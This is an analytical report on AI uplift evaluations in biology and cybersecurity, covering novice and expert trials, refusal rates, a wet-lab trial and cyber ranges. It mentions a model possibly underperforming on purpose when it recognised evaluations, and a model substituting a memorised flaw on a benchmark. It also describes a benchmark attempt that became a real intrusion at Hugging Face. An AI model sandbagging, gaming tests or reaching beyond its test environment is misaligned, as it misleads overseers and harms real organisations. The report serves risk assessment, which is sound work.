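Trials of newer models suggest that speed has improved more than quality. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results that Anthropic published in November 2026. Graders estimated that the reports participants produced with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in a scenario about rare earths. But no report so far has scored above 3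 out of 10 for feasibility.

Graders and participants estimated the time saved, but measuring it would require a comparison with people who didn't have the model. The time saved could also matter less than it seems to if the finished plan wouldn't work. But someone who can draft a plan in two days instead of three weeks has more time to revise it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 likewise describes weaknesses that limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts, several of them unchanged since Mythos 5.1. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its decision. He also doubts that these trials would give warning of a sudden improvement.

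OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology, the same level as its recent predecessors. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that results fell slightly on the tests for High capability and rose slightly on those for Critical. The model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi worries that it may have underperformed on purpose. If it did, its scores could understate how much the model would help a user.

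### Why users can score lower than the model

A user who copied every answer from a model would get the same score as the model. Someone who makes their own decisions may reject some correct answers, but may also correct some wrong ones:

user's score = (model's score × share of right answers kept) + (share the model gets wrong × share of those corrected)

People using a model score higher than the model alone only if they correct more of its answers than they spoil. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right. A novice who keeps 80% of its right answers and corrects 10% of its mistakes scores 52%, which is worse than copying the model's answers. An expert who keeps 95% and corrects 40% scores 73%.

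In the novice trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking can lower the score of someone who can't tell which answer is right. Even when participants were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

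Experts can also miss a model's errors. Those who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic found it most helpful on the subjects they knew least about, and one warned that this might be partly because people miss mistakes outside their own field. Graders in the scenario trial saw a related problem, where the model developed participants' unworkable ideas without challenging them. A benchmark would not detect this failure, because experts write its questions, which do not start from a user's bad idea.

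Asking the wrong questions is another possible cause, though it is harder to separate from poor judgment. Most novices used the models for research and asked for direct answers, and participants rated explanations and help finding information as most useful. But the researchers' analysis of the written answers suggests that correcting major errors may have contributed more to the gains. Participants may therefore have used the models too little to check their own work.

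Lack of practice could make all of these problems worse. Some participants had already tested models or learned to write prompts, but the trial did not compare trained users with untrained ones. On most task sets, scores with models rose as people kept working, while scores without them hardly changed, so a trial with short time limits could understate uplift.

Part of the gap may also come from comparing participants with the best model. They spread their questions across many models, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which was released halfway through the trial. Participants could therefore score below the best model even if they used the others perfectly.

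#### Refusals

A model may also know the answer and refuse to give it, which can lower its score. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, has the same weights (learned parameters) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%.

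Astra was right on roughly 89% of the questions it answered and Rosalind on 86%, so refusals can account for the whole 15-point difference. Someone who bypassed Astra's refusals might get much more help than its 63.3% score implies.

Refusals probably mattered in the RAND study, whose participants used public versions of the models and had trouble getting past their safeguards. They seem to have mattered less in the later novice trial, where 89.6% of participants using models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. That figure comes largely from an automated analysis of participants' written comments. The analysis is not very reliable, since it also found signs of model refusals in the comments of 22% of people in the control condition, who were not using models.

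Safeguards also change quickly, so a trial of a public model may soon be out of date. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%, but continued to bar dual-use work in areas such as virology. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the less capable Opus 5.

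Refusals cannot explain the errors in the Mythos Preview trial, because participants used a version without safeguards. The model working alone made almost as many critical errors as the biologists using it. On that task, the main limit seems to have been the model's ability rather than how people used it.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

Novices have more to gain on question sets because they start with little knowledge. Experts may gain more when they write plans, since they can ask more precise questions and reject bad suggestions. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, experts gained more than three times as much in accuracy as students did, and twice as much in completeness (0.82 points against 0.41). The results were too uncertain to show that the difference was real, and GPT-4 was far weaker than current models.

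Training in biology does not always protect people from a model's mistakes. In a small trial, Esvelt (2025) had graduate-trained biologists predict the consequences of a biological development they had not studied. Those with models did slightly worse than those without, though not statistically significantly so, partly because the models' false statements misled them. Protection seems to depend on knowledge of the particular subject, which a general scientific education may not provide.

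The expert testing of Mythos Preview supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The median was 2, which meant the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Most worked with it towards plans they judged to have only narrow gaps, but closing those gaps still required substantial outside expertise. The PhD-level biologists in the scenario trial had the same model but lacked the specialists' experience, and all their plans had critical shortcomings.

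## From written advice to laboratory work

To find out whether written advice leads to success in the laboratory, researchers have to watch people do the physical work. The largest public trial of this kind, run in 2025 by the research non-profit Active Site, found that AI gave novices no significant benefit on tasks that model the making of a virus. AI did seem to help with many of the smaller steps, and a later study of participants' notebooks traced many failures to wrong choices made before the physical work began.

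### How the trial worked

The participants came from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were not new to science, though. Half came from biological fields and another third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics. About 81% were undergraduates.

All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and 76 to work without them. Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but they could not post questions or use email, so nobody could ask an expert for help. The model group could also use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous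 requests.

Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks:

1. Micropipetting: measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately.
2. Cell culture: keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations.
3. Molecular cloning: joining pieces of DNA into two specified plasmids, which are small circular DNA molecules.
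4. Virus production: using cells to make a harmless virus.
5. RNA quantification: measuring how much RNA a sample contains.

The second, third and fourth tasks formed the core sequence. The instructions gave the goal of each task but no method. Participants had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as time allowed.

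Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two coordinators who did no judging collected the samples under code names and mixed those from the two groups. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began. After it ended, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because the small amounts of DNA they had supplied made the original mark too hard to reach. They made this change before learning who had been in which group.

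The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which are both parts of a real project. Staff also supplied the DNA for virus production, so participants did not carry their product from one task to the next. Completing the core sequence therefore showed that one person could do each of the three tasks separately, which is easier than linking them in a single project.

### What the novices achieved

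The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but not on cloning or on the core sequence as a whole.

| Task | With models | Without models | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
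| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 53 of 77 people succeeding with models and 42 of 76 without them (P = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed a median of three attempts instead of four.

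Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). This comparison is a little less secure because access to models could have affected who kept attending, but there is no obvious sign that it did, since 64 people from each group met the attendance rule. A more serious weakness is that Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

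Cell culture depends on skills that people usually learn from a teacher, such as preventing contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the novices working without a model succeeded at it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos may have replaced some of the teaching.

In the table, the model group did better on two of the three core tasks but slightly worse on completing all three. Nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had completed the core sequence. Five of the nine people who produced the virus without models also succeeded at cloning, compared with only four of the 14 who produced it with models. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

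The same people also tended to succeed at both cloning and virus production. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, multiplying their success rates would have predicted that 2.8% of the model group and 2.2% of the other group would complete the sequence. The actual rate was about twice the prediction in the model group and three times the prediction in the other group.

### Why the result is uncertain

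Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of those with them to complete the core sequence. They based these figures on assumed success rates for each task, which for people without models were 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production. Multiplying these rates gives 13%, but they also assumed that people who did well at one task would tend to do well at another, which raised the figure to 18.8%.

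The planned success rate for cell culture was close to the actual rate of 55%. But only 18% of participants succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, each less than a third of the planned rate. As a result, only nine people in the trial completed the sequence, so one or two chance successes could change the comparison between the groups. If two more people with access to models had finished, their group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

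A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. The planners chose the number of participants to give 90% power for the effect they expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the low completion rate that occurred, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Detecting that increase with 90% power would take about 440 people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

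The trial still rules out a large increase in the share of novices who finish within eight weeks. The confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with models to 6.9 points higher. That is well below the 21.6-point difference the trial's planners expected and the 15 points predicted by the experts and superforecasters surveyed beforehand. But so few people finished without models that a gain of less than 7 points could still double the number who succeed, and the trial does not rule that out.

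#### Combining the tasks

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that access to AI models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI access helped at all was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

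The estimate of 1.42 is for a single task. In the same analysis, the estimated gain for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the single-task gain had applied independently to three tasks in a row, people with AI models would have been about 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the models helped less with cloning than with the other tasks.

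### A pilot with an easier task

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller trial with an older model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. The work took about three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before.

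| | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed day 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Passed day 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The difference between three people finishing and one could be due to chance, even though it looks large. If the model had no effect and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the model group about a quarter of the time.

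Those who failed could try again, and one more person in each group then finished. That makes four of five with the model and two of five without it, although the paper gives the second figure as three of five. In both groups, an expert gave brief guidance to people who were stuck, so the second attempts do not show what novices could do alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to be a good test of uplift, because people could mostly complete it without a model. They recommend tasks that few or no people in the comparison group can finish. The Active Site trial nearly met this condition, but its result shows that such a trial needs far more people if the model group also does badly. Detecting a doubling in the success rate with 90% power would require only about 43 people in each group if the starting rate were 30%, a tenth of the number needed when it is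 close to 6%.

They also recommend dividing the work into segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. This produces more data about the later segments. But people who would normally have dropped out also attempt those segments, so the pass rates differ from the conversion rates in an uninterrupted project.

The pilot also revealed a problem that a written test could easily miss. In early sessions, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could respond to video and speech. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, but participants then complained that its long, detailed answers slowed them down.

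### Progress before the final step

In a completion rate, someone who fails at the last step counts the same as someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, from starting each task to succeeding at it. For every step except the final step of cloning, a larger share of the model group reached it. Active Site's plain-language account of the trial gives this result as 16 out of 17 steps, with the same exception.

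The 21 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a lead at the beginning tends to reappear at each later step. Some of the lead may also come from people being more willing to start. When Hong and colleagues analysed how far people got in each task as a single result, the probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. This is reasonably good evidence of some benefit, but weaker than "21 out of 22" suggests.

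An early lead also did not always last. For each task, the researchers set a milestone that came before full success. In three tasks, everyone who succeeded must also have passed the milestone, so we can calculate how many of those who passed it went on to succeed.

| Task | Group | Reached milestone | Succeeded | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | With models | 58 | 53 | 91% |
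| Cell culture | Without models | 49 | 42 | 86% |
| Molecular cloning | With models | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | Without models | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| RNA quantification | With models | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| RNA quantification | Without models | 7 | 5 | 71% |

In RNA quantification, twice as many people reached the milestone with models, but their lead shrank from seven people to three by the end. In cloning, more people reached the milestone with models, but fewer finished. The models may have helped less skilled people reach the milestone, and these people then found the last part harder. The models may also have given poor advice about the last part. The numbers are too small to show which explanation is right, or even that the share of people who finished after reaching the milestone really differed between the groups.

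#### More use did not bring more success

The model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but individual use varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the units of text that models process) over the trial. About 40% never uploaded an image. Neither the amount of text nor the number of images predicted who would succeed at cell culture.

Reasoning ability was a better predictor. Each one-standard-deviation increase on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture. Access to models was associated with a similar increase, to about 1.8 times the odds.

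As the weeks passed, people without models became more confident that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less confident that the models were helping. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the change does not simply reflect how hard the tasks were. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that seemed plausible but were wrong.

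### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Wrong answers seem to have mattered most in the cloning task. Participants first had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a suitable method for joining them. This requires no manual skill, and a model can help if it has the DNA sequences. Participants then had to join the pieces and do the rest of the work by hand.

In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with access to models requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed. On these figures, 44 people had the right materials but could not make them work, which suggests that lack of manual skill was the main obstacle.

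In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND gave a different account of the same task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They explain that many of the requests counted as correct contained several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, so someone who was unsure could ask for extra pieces and still be marked correct. The researchers therefore read participants' laboratory notebooks to find out which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

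They found that 27 people used a wrong combination, including the four whose requests the original analysis had counted as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method to join them. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked.

| Stage | Original analysis | Conversion rate | Reanalysis | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the model group | 77 | | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% | 60 | 78% |
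| Had the right pieces | 56 | 93% | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | not counted | | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 21% | 12 | 41% |

The overall success rate is still 12 out of 77, or about 16%, because the reanalysis changes only the stage at which people failed. Among the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed, the original analysis attributed 44 of the failures to the hands-on work. In the reanalysis, 31 had already made a wrong choice, and the other 17 failed after choosing correctly. The estimated success rate for the hands-on work therefore nearly doubles, from 21% to 41%.

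This matters for forecasts, because a model with better answers could prevent many of the wrong choices but would do less for manual skill.

Some wrong choices may not have been the model's mistake, since participants could ignore good advice or fail to ask for any. But when Rodriguez and colleagues read the conversations, they found that models often gave incorrect advice. They also found that the 2025 models did much worse with badly written prompts than newer models do. Some of the errors therefore occurred because a novice asked a poor question and the model could not handle it.

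#### If everyone had chosen correctly

The conversion rates make it possible to estimate how much the wrong choices cost. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and the right method, and that 41% of them had then succeeded in the laboratory:

60 × (12 ÷ 29) ≈ 25 people

The model group's success rate for cloning would then be 32% instead of 16%. The rate in the group without models was 18%, so the risk ratio would rise from 0.85 to about 1.75.

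This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the 31 people who chose wrongly would have done as well in the laboratory as the 29 who chose correctly. Someone careful enough to find the right pieces of DNA may also be more careful with the physical work. If the 31 had succeeded at half the rate of the others, the total would be about 18 people (24%). At a quarter of the rate, it would be about 15 people (20%), hardly better than the group without models.

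The 41% could also be too high because it uses each person's last attempt. If someone chose correctly at first, failed because of poor technique, and then switched to the wrong pieces, the reanalysis would count this as a wrong choice, not a failure of technique. But people with the right advice from the start would have had more time to practise, which could have raised their success rate. With 29 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 41% runs from about 26% to 59%. Applying those rates to the other 31 people gives a total of between 20 and 30.

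The calculation also keeps the other group's success rate at 18%. Some people in that group probably chose the wrong pieces too, so the model group's wrong choices do not by themselves explain why the two groups did about equally well. Measuring how much bad advice reduced uplift would require comparing how often each group chose wrongly.

Better cloning results would also not carry over fully to the core sequence. Only 14 people in the model group produced the virus, so even with perfect advice on cloning, no more than 14 (18%) could have completed all three tasks. If cloning success had doubled both in the whole group and among those 14, about eight people would have completed all three, or roughly 11%, compared with 6.6% in the group without models.

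### Agents that design DNA without a novice

RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) describes a test of a similar stage that used AI agents instead of the novice. These are models that can use tools and carry out several steps by themselves. Each agent had access to a simulated control panel for a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA, and had to design pieces that would join to form a longer sequence. The two targets were a harmless fluorescent protein and part of an influenza virus.

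According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, models released before GPT-5 consistently overlooked a detail the DNA pieces needed to join correctly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every scoring criterion, including expert review. Someone with the right knowledge could easily have fixed the older models' error, but a novice might not have noticed it until the laboratory work failed.

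Researchers also tested one design physically. An agent using o3, one of the older models, designed DNA for the fluorescent protein. When researchers built the DNA and put it into bacteria, the bacteria glowed green. The agent's written laboratory instructions needed only minor changes. One success is not enough to estimate how often a given computer score leads to working DNA, and it provides little evidence of how well a novice would have done with the same instructions.

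Novices in the Active Site trial also had access to o3, yet many failed to choose the right DNA. The tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the agents received a clear goal and direct access to the tool they needed, whereas the novices had to work out what to ask the model and what information to give it.

Refusals limited the test with influenza. Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused every influenza request, and o3 and Opus 4 also refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. RAND warns against treating the refusals as effective protection, because its researchers made no serious attempt to get around them.

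### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the cloning task. Queen and Zou (2026) found a similar pattern in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, when they tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 22 of the effects had largely disappeared, and another 17 had become much weaker. Most of those that disappeared were failures of ability, such as arithmetic mistakes or invented references. The specific errors that models made in a trial from summer 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the errors current models make.

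But fewer errors in the advice don't necessarily mean greater uplift. Seventeen of the 77 people with models never requested any materials for cloning, and better advice about which pieces to use would have helped them only if it also got them started. With the newer models, more people might also reach the hands-on stage but fail there. The newer models' better answers are a reason to expect more uplift than in 2025, but measuring how much would require a new trial.

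Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial as models improve, but it does not appear to have published a repeat with newer models by early December 2026. A repeat of the same size might still be inconclusive. If better advice raised success at cloning to 32% while the rate without models stayed at 18%, a trial with about 77 people in each group would have only about a 60% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Recording which pieces of DNA people used, as well as which they requested, would at least separate wrong choices from poor technique without requiring more participants.

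## From hacking exercises to attacks on real systems

Cybersecurity is the best field for comparing early tests with later outcomes. A model can attempt every stage of a cyberattack using only a computer, so testers can follow one model from short exercises to real software without anyone having to learn laboratory skills. Real attackers also sometimes leave evidence of how their attacks went, which almost never happens in biology.

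### Isolated exercises

The earliest and cheapest tests are mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Cybench, a widely used benchmark, has 40 professional-level challenges from four human competitions. It scores a model by the share it solves and rates each challenge's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview has essentially saturated Cybench.

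The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of 96 exercises at four levels of difficulty. Those at the hardest level usually require more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. No model could complete one before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

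AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Both succeeded nearly every time on the longest exercises. But only six exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so the set can't show at what length these models would start to fail.

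### Known flaws in real software

The next kind of test uses flaws that people have already found in real programs. The model has to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner did not intend. The mildest exploits only crash the program, while the most serious let an attacker run their own code.

A model can be good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic had three models search for new flaws in 228 open-source projects, from about 830 starting points, and then try to exploit any they found.

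| Model | Trials in which it found a flaw | Times it took full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The three models found flaws equally often, but Mythos 5.1 took full control about four times as often as Opus 5. It still did so in only about 2% of trials, assuming one trial per starting point.

Anthropic found a similar difference when it gave the models crashes that an earlier model had discovered in the web browser Firefox. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87.2% of trials and full control in 52.4%, a conversion rate of 60%. Mythos 5 gained at least partial control in 90.0% and full control in 88.4%, a conversion rate of 98%. The two models would have scored almost the same if the test had measured only partial control. Anthropic also left some of the browser's defences out of the test, so even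 full control there would not be enough to attack an ordinary user.

Partial credit can hide the same gap. ExploitBench awards points for progress towards full control of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% but did not gain full control through any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so through 20 on average.

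Models may also remember old flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, but it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original benchmark to 39.0% on OpenAI's version with newer flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the two figures may not be on the same scale. The 100% gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of gaining full control.

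### Simulated networks

A real intrusion requires many steps in the right order. To test whether models can carry out such a sequence, AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Result on earlier tests | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
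|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 on exercises | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Level with GLM-5.2 on exercises | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 32% on ExploitBench | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 73% on expert exercises | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% on five of the six longest exercises | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 100% on all six longest exercises | – | 6 of 10 |
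| Leading US models, July 2026 | Full control on 20 of 41 ExploitBench flaws | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the range.

GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview did almost equally well on the longest exercises, but Mythos Preview completed the range twice as often. With ten runs each, that difference could be chance. Even a real difference of this size would be hard to detect with exercises. If all 32 steps were equally difficult, a model would need to pass each one 96.3% of the time to complete 30% of its runs, and 98.4% of the time to complete 60%. Telling those two pass rates apart reliably would take about 900 attempts per model.

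But the steps vary in difficulty. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, including three complete runs, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, did as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's exercises but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the range. The gap was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which matched Opus 4.5 on the exercises but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Exercise scores therefore overstated how close both models were to the leading ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the range results as weaker evidence than the exercise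 results, because AISI has only a few ranges.

Price matters too, because attackers can try again. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but they would all fail if the model always stalled at the same step. If a model instead completed one run in ten, and its runs were independent, ten runs would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

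AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI doesn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Scores on other multi-step tests are similarly lower than on exercises. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, counts only attacks that a model completes from start to finish. Mythos Preview, which had saturated Cybench, scored 29.2%, and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, according to Epoch AI. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

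#### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges have no staff or security software to stop an intruder, and setting off alerts doesn't count against a model. The ranges are also deliberately built with a path to the goal. Each attack starts inside the network, so the pass rate doesn't reflect the difficulty of getting in. If a model that completed 70% of its runs could get into only one real network in ten, and did equally well once inside, its overall success rate would be 7%.

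Even slightly watchful defenders could greatly reduce the completion rate of the 32-step attack. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, a 70% completion rate would fall to about 14%.

Researchers have begun to build ranges that fill some of these gaps. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI attackers face the same networks with and without AI defenders, so that any difference in success comes from the defence. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has models break into a network from outside and then spread to several machines. It concludes that current AI systems cannot yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

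Some of what the ranges leave out would make attacks easier. A criminal can choose the weakest of thousands of organisations, whereas a model on a range has one target. Attackers may also be able to skip stages. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by using the progress another had already made on the same target. AISI also expects models to get further with larger token budgets.

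### Live systems

The hardest tests use current products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is especially useful because it compares two models on exercises, multi-step scenarios and live systems.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra ÷ Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Exercises: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | 1.2 |
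| Exercises: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |
| Complete multi-step scenarios | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
| Real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 2.5 |

The exercise scores suggested that Astra was only a modest improvement over Sol, but Astra was more than twice as successful at the two later stages. Sol had already scored so high on two of the three kinds of exercise that Astra had little room to improve, so the saturated early test understated the difference between them. In the comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, the exercises made a weaker model look equal to a stronger one.

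Astra hardly improved at avoiding detection. Because AISI's ranges do not penalise models for setting off alerts, better results there may overstate how much more dangerous a new model is to a well-defended company.

Experts' predictions of difficulty were also a poor guide to how often Sol, the older model, would succeed. Irregular grouped the real systems by expected difficulty, and Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the group expected to be hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

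Astra successfully attacked the hardened browser and operating system that OpenAI's specialists gave it. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the specialists then realised that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. The specialists supervised the work but gave the model no ideas or directions.

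OpenAI's and Irregular's findings may differ because of the targets or the resources Astra had. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, web access and up to 64 agents working under it, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. OpenAI's two successes show that such attacks are possible, but the success rate is unknown because OpenAI does not say how many targets Astra tried.

Counts of flaws found by software companies are another late-stage measurement. When Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their own products, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that spending could explain much of this increase, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and that earlier models might have found many of the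 same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### When tested models reached real companies

In 2026, several tests reached beyond the systems their designers had intended. The Hugging Face intrusion was real, although it began as an attempt to do well on a benchmark. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The company later introduced strict controls on training and testing, and it now uses a version of the benchmark that stays offline throughout each run, which makes the test safer but less like a real attack.

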